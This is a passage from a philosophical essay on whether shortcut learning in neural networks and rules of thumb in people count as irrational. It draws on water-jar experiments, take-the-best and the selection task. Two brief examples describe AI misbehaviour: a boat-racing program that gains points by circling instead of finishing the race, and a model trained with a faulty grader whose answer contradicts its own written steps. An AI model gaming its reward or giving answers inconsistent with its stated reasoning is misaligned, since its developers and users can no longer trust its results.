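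Buckner (2021) distinguishes the explanatory question of why a system acted as it did from the justificatory question of whether its decision was correct or trustworthy. People often confuse the two. A true account of the causes may not convince anyone that the decision was justified, and people may be satisfied by a justification that omits those causes. In one experiment he describes, people rated several kinds of explanation for the moves of a program playing Frogger. They preferred justifications modelled on what human players had said, and the more accurately an explanation described the program's actual grounds, the less they liked it.

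People's own explanations have the same weakness. In studies of choice blindness, experimenters ask people to choose between options, then secretly hand them the one they rejected. Most people go on to explain why they chose it. Buckner concludes that critics often compare machines with an idealised picture of human thought. He also distrusts the demand for "genuine" rationality or learning, because critics can raise the standard whenever a machine meets it.

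He is right that requiring a true account of one's own reasons is too strict, since it would exclude a good deal of human reasoning. But it seems that a system must at least be able to respond well to evidence before it can respond badly. The thermometer has no other information it could have used, whereas an image classifier receives the whole picture and could have learned to use the shape. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the classifier's training data and the picture support its answer, whether or not it has beliefs.

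Models that write out their reasoning are easier to judge. The model trained with a faulty grader wrote that it had to add 1 and 15, then answered 15. Its answer contradicts its written steps, so it fails the coherence standard, and anyone can check this.

The standard of means and ends is harder to apply because it isn't obvious whose ends count. Buckner mentions a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by steering in tight circles, which let it collect bonus items forever. This was an excellent way to raise the score, but the program never finished the race. The designers had rewarded the score, so if the program had an aim at all, it was probably a high score, and the mistake was the designers'.

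If classifiers can't be irrational, every shortcut they take is trivially a shortcut without irrationality. The opposite case, irrationality without a shortcut, could then occur only in people and perhaps in machines that can state and contradict their own premises.

### Choosing location when shape fits equally well

The network that sorted stars from moons by location is the simplest case for deciding whether a shortcut involves a mistake in reasoning. In its training images, both location and shape predicted every label correctly. Probability theory allows an exact statement of what such images can show. Let *R*₁ be the hypothesis that location determines the label and *R*₂ the hypothesis that shape does. After the learner has seen the images,

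P(*R*₁ | images) / P(*R*₂ | images) = [P(*R*₁) / P(*R*₂)] × [P(images | *R*₁) / P(images | *R*₂)].

Both hypotheses predict all the labels equally well, so the last fraction is 1. The odds are the same after 4,000 images as before the first, and would be the same after four million. The images can't make location the wrong choice, just as emeralds examined before 2030 can't make "grue" the wrong one. The network therefore made no error in using its data.

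The learner may have been overconfident. Suppose it began with even odds on the shape and location hypotheses, and now sees a star where only moons used to appear. The two hypotheses give opposite answers, and the evidence favours neither. By Feldman and Conee's standard, the learner should suspend judgement, as we should about whether the number of ducks in the world is even. A network has to pick a label, but it can give each label a probability of 50%. If it gives "moon" 99%, it is much more confident than its evidence justifies. This kind of overconfidence does occur. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty.

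Background knowledge affects the starting odds. People know that an object usually stays the same kind of thing when it moves. Someone who began with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of shape would still have those odds after seeing the images, so answering by location would be a mistake. A newly created network has no such knowledge. It has an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that influence which rules it learns most easily. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the network's architecture, training data, objective and method of adjusting its numbers. They stress that data can't replace such assumptions.

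The convolutional network in the experiment could not use location because its designers had built it that way. This made it better equipped for the task, but it hadn't reasoned any better. If Quine is right, evolution similarly built in part of the human preference for shape. People have also watched objects move all their lives, which gives them evidence the first network never had.

A model trained on much of the web has processed many sentences in which "not" doesn't create a contradiction, and it can usually explain why the word alone isn't enough to create one. If it still calls a pair of sentences contradictory because one contains "not", it resembles Goldman's person who has a justified belief but fails to connect it with the conclusion. The charge of irrationality is more plausible for such a model than for a small network trained only on 4,000 pictures, even if both lose the same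 number of points on shifted data.

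## Human rules of thumb under the same definition

The performance definition applies to people as well as machines, because it only compares results on two kinds of test. Since the 1940s, psychologists have run experiments in which people practise a method on one kind of problem and then face problems where it fails. It is also easier to ask whether a person's use of the method was rational, because people have goals and can say something about their reasons.

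### The water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a large set of experiments in which people solved problems about measuring water. Each problem describes three unmarked jars and an amount to measure out with them. In one, jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100 units in B.

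The formula B − A − 2C solves every practice problem. Participants then get critical problems, which can be solved with either the formula or a single step, and extinction problems, which can be solved only with the single step.

| Problem | A | B | C | Goal | B − A − 2C | Single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C = 20 |
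| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C = 25 |

Nearly everyone in Luchins's control groups, which had no practice, found the single step. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that college freshmen in one of Luchins's studies gave the long solution 77% of the time on the first two critical problems. When schoolchildren believed they were taking a timed test that would affect their grades, only 3 of 98 solved the extinction problem.

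Luchins recalls in *On Being Wertheimer's Student* that a member of his thesis committee thought the differences were impossibly large. Luchins repeated the experiment in one of that professor's classes, and most of the students used the roundabout method.

Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 undergraduates different amounts of practice.

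| Practice problems | Took the single step on both of the first critical problems | Solved the extinction problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

The groups were small, and the trend in the last column only just reached statistical significance, but practice seems to have harmed performance on the unfamiliar problem. It also made students faster at the familiar kind. Those given one practice problem spent an average of 32 seconds on it, while those given 40 spent 18 seconds on the last.

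By the performance definition, the formula is a shortcut, even though it is the longer method. It works on problems like the practice ones but fails on one that could be solved by working out each problem from its own numbers, which is the intended solution. The formula gives the right answer on the critical problems, so answers to them can't reveal the failure.

Whether the students were irrational depends on the problem and on what the experimenter asked for. After 40 successes, they had good evidence that the formula would work on the next problem. Shulman points out that a practised person can apply it in a few seconds and might need longer to stop and find the direct method. Crooks and McNeil had asked for speed and accuracy, so using the formula on the critical problems was a sensible way to follow instructions. In *Mind the Trap*, which used similar problems, the instructions were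 to find the simplest and shortest solution, so someone who gave the long solution missed the stated goal.

The extinction problem is different because simple arithmetic shows that the formula gives 42, not 25. A student who wrote down the formula without checking it ignored available evidence. Another student might have seen that it failed but been unable to think of anything else, which is a failure of imagination more than of rationality. Crooks and McNeil scored answers only as correct or incorrect, so their figures don't separate these two cases. A summary of related research in *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* suggests that many people do look for another solution but get stuck because they keep starting with the wrong part of the old one.

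### Studying for the exam

People also carry over formulas they learned at school. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes a study in which Weber and colleagues gave people probability problems stated as simple counts, which usually makes such problems easier. Many participants converted the counts back into probabilities and lost the benefit.

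Educational researchers use the term surface learning for rote study that works only under narrow test conditions. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate it with two pupils. Bob has memorized a chapter about Hannibal, while Alice has spent weeks trying to understand the period. When a multiple-choice exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had, Bob does better. Geirhos and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Karen Scouller and write that surface learning helps on typical multiple-choice exams but usually fails on essays, and that setting essays discourages it.

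An essay is an imperfect out-of-distribution test because it also requires writing skill. A student can understand Hannibal's campaigns and still do badly, much as a language model can fail a test because of unfamiliar grammar. Multiple-choice questions that apply the same ideas to a different war would be a cleaner test.

Students also usually know the format in advance and study accordingly. A surprise essay would expose students who had learned by rote, which resembles testing a network on shifted data. An announced essay would lead some of them to study differently, which resembles changing the data the network trains on. Evidence that essays discourage rote study is therefore partly evidence about the effects of training.

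### Take-the-best

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues reject the coherence standard as a test of all good reasoning. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) call a rule of thumb, or heuristic, ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of an environment.

Their best-known example is a heuristic called take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, describe how a person could use it to decide which of two German cities has more inhabitants:

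1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, think of the most reliable cue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league.
3. If one city has the cue and the other, as far as you know, does not, choose the city that has it and ignore everything else you know.
4. Otherwise, try the next most reliable cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

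Someone using the take-the-best rule to judge whether Hamburg or Heidelberg is larger, and who knows that only Hamburg has a top football team, picks Hamburg without checking any more cues. In a computer simulation by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, take-the-best was at least as fast and accurate as every competing method, including multiple regression, which weighs all the cues together.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein extended the comparison to 20 sets of data. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. On the half used for fitting, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On the other half, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, while regression used 7.7.

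The usual explanation is that a method's expected squared error is the sum of three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that remains when a method's predictions are averaged over many training samples, and variance is how much those predictions change from one sample to another. A flexible method has low bias but can fit accidents of its sample, which raises its variance. A simple heuristic has few numbers to adjust, so it may do better overall despite a larger bias. Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, use the same reasoning to argue for building simple heuristics into household assistants.

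This explanation concerns samples from the same source. Both halves of each data set came from one source, so the comparison was an in-distribution test. It shows that take-the-best resists overfitting, but it provides little evidence of how the rule performs when the environment changes. The rule that sorts stars from moons by location has almost no variance and no bias on images like its training images, but it still fails when the shapes appear in different locations.

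Some simple rules cope with change. In *Why we need biased AI* (2022), Fabi and Hagendorff cite a comparison in which a heuristic that relied on the most recent observations predicted flu better than Google Flu Trends, which used 45 variables based on 50 million search queries. Such a heuristic can adjust as soon as a change appears in the data, while a model fitted to old searches can't adjust until someone updates it. So a rule that ignores most of the available information isn't necessarily a shortcut.

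Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson have objected that take-the-best is simple only once someone has put the cues in order. The 83 cities make 3,403 pairs, so checking all nine cues on every pair takes 30,627 comparisons. A person could learn a rough order from experience or from other people, but a rule can still take little work to use and a lot to learn, as a neural network's often does.

### The selection task

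Take-the-best would do badly on a quiz made up only of pairs in which the smaller city has the football team. Leverkusen, for instance, has a top-league team but about half as many inhabitants as Bonn, which has none. Gigerenzer and his colleagues suspect that many laboratory puzzles resemble such a quiz. Psychologists choose them because people get them wrong, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often the same habits fail in everyday life.

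The best-studied of these puzzles is Peter Wason's selection task, which came up earlier in a version with half-covered circles. In the version with letters and numbers, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other, and people have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule.

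As in the version with circles, the logical answer is the two cards that could break the rule, here A and 7. The 4 can't break it, because the rule allows any letter on the other side of a 4. Usually at most about one person in ten answers correctly. Most people choose A alone or A and 4.

In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that this common choice is a good way to gather information. They assumed that people treat the cards as a sample from a larger world, and want to know whether the rule holds in that world or the two properties are unrelated. Uncertainty about the hypotheses is

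*H* = −Σ *P*(*h*) log₂ *P*(*h*),

where *P*(*h*) is the probability of hypothesis *h*. The value of a card is how much turning it over should reduce *H* on average.

Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that a drug always causes a rash and that it has nothing to do with rashes. In the first case, 10% of her patients take the drug and 20% have a rash. Her uncertainty is 1 bit. She then examines a patient who takes the drug. The chance of a rash is 100% under the first hypothesis and 20% under the second, so she expects one with a probability of 60%. A rash would make the first hypothesis 83% likely and leave 0.65 bits of uncertainty, while clear skin would rule that hypothesis out and leave none. Her expected information gain is therefore 1 − 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.61 bits.

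The table shows the gain from each kind of patient, and what happens if the drug and the rash are both common.

| Patient she examines | Matching card | Gain if 10% take the drug and 20% have a rash | Gain if 60% take the drug and 80% have a rash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drug | A | 0.61 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Has a rash | 4 | 0.15 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Has no rash | 7 | 0.05 bits | 0.40 bits |
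| Doesn't take the drug | K | 0.01 bits | 0.07 bits |

When both properties are rare, the order of the gains matches how often people choose the cards. Most patients without a rash don't take the drug under either hypothesis, so asking them usually does little to distinguish the two. When the properties are common, the patient without a rash becomes the best choice. Oaksford and Chater argue that the properties people make rules about are usually rare, since most things are not ravens and most people don't have a rash.

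This account also partly excuses some people in the earlier experiment, who saw the last card break the rule and still insisted that they had needed only the first. A card can be unlikely to be informative beforehand and still turn out to be decisive. But they were wrong about this puzzle, which concerned only the four cards. The 4 gives no relevant information in such a puzzle, however rare the properties are elsewhere.

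Jonathan Evans proposed a simpler explanation, that people pick the cards the rule mentions. If the rule is that a card with an A does *not* have a 4, the correct cards are A and 4, and most people choose them. Oaksford and Chater can also explain this result, because not having a 4 is a common property, which makes the card with the 4 more informative than the one without. Experiments that varied how common the properties were have had mixed results, so it is still unclear which explanation is right.

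Picking the named cards is a fairly pure shortcut if Evans is right, because it solves one version of the puzzle and fails another that correct reasoning would solve. On Oaksford and Chater's account, people are instead using a sound method for a different task. Their scores on the original puzzle are the same either way.

### When the unusual environment is the one people live in

The psychologist Keith Stanovich, often writing with Richard West, accepts that many heuristics suited the environments in which they evolved, but argues that people now spend much of their lives in other environments. People dealing with insurance policies, medical statistics and legal contracts often have to set aside what seems natural and reason from the stated terms. He also distinguishes what helped our ancestors' genes spread from what helps a person today reach her own goals.

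Some environments change because other people exploit the heuristics. People can often pick the larger of two cities by choosing the one they recognise, because large cities appear in the news more often. The same heuristic works less well for choosing products when companies pay to make their names familiar.

Stanovich and West also found that students with higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, were more likely to solve the abstract selection task. They took this as evidence against the idea that the usual answer is the better one. It is some evidence, but these students may instead have been better at working out what the experimenter wanted.

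A forum post, *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?*, summarises a defence of heuristics that applies even in modern environments. Perfect reasoning by probability theory would take an impossible amount of computation, so heuristics may be close to the best use of our brains. This may excuse a person who has two seconds to decide, but it is less convincing when she has an hour and a calculator to assess a mortgage contract.

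So the relevance of a puzzle depends on how often people meet problems like it. An auditor who checks whether every large payment has a receipt must look at the payments without receipts, for the same reason that someone solving the puzzle must turn over the 7. Such checks are common in modern work, although people do much better when the rule has a familiar setting, as in the version with envelopes and stamps. The problem Stanovich describes is therefore real, though puzzles with abstract letters and numbers may exaggerate it.

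### A network's shortcut in its original environment

Fabi and Hagendorff extend ecological rationality to neural networks. They suggest that a network's shortcut is the artificial counterpart of the single clever cue that animals often rely on. Their example is a network that recognises cows on meadows but not on beaches. If its task was to classify cows on meadows, they argue, the network suits the task perfectly and its learning is ecologically rational in the original environment. They blame the experimenters for supplying too little variety. Similarly, they argue that rote learning may be "totally valid" for students whose goal is a good grade, and that nobody should blame those students for not pursuing the examiner's goal.

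They are right that failing on a beach doesn't show that the network learned badly from its photographs. But a shortcut does well on in-distribution tests by definition, so nearly every shortcut will count as ecologically rational in its original environment. Even a rule that answers "cow" to everything makes no mistakes in a field that contains only cows. The two verdicts were independent in the argument from Maya's reviews, but they aren't under this standard, and ecological rationality doesn't distinguish useful rules from dangerous ones.

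The original environment may also be one that no user ever works in. A network that identifies cows by detecting grass can't tell cows from sheep on a meadow, because both stand on grass. It succeeds only in its original environment, a collection of photographs where cows appear on grass and other animals mostly don't.

The pneumonia network has the same problem. Fabi and Hagendorff write that it does very well on images from the same hospital and failed completely at a new one. But it did no better at either training hospital system alone than at the new one. Identifying which system an image came from helped only when a test mixed images from both, so it would not help a doctor at one hospital tell which of her own patients have pneumonia.

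Their general case for heuristics, that simple rules adapt better when the future differs from the past, has a similar problem. It is a good reason to use the recency rule for flu, but it does not justify a shortcut, which fails under that kind of change.

The comparison with students depends on whose goal counts. A student who wants a good grade and knows the exam is multiple-choice can reasonably decide to memorize the chapter. If she also needs the material for next year's course, memorizing it serves one of her goals and harms another. A medical student's future patients also have an interest in what she understands, whatever grade she wanted. A network has at most the objective its developers gave it, such as low error on the training labels, which matters to a patient only if it leads to a correct diagnosis.
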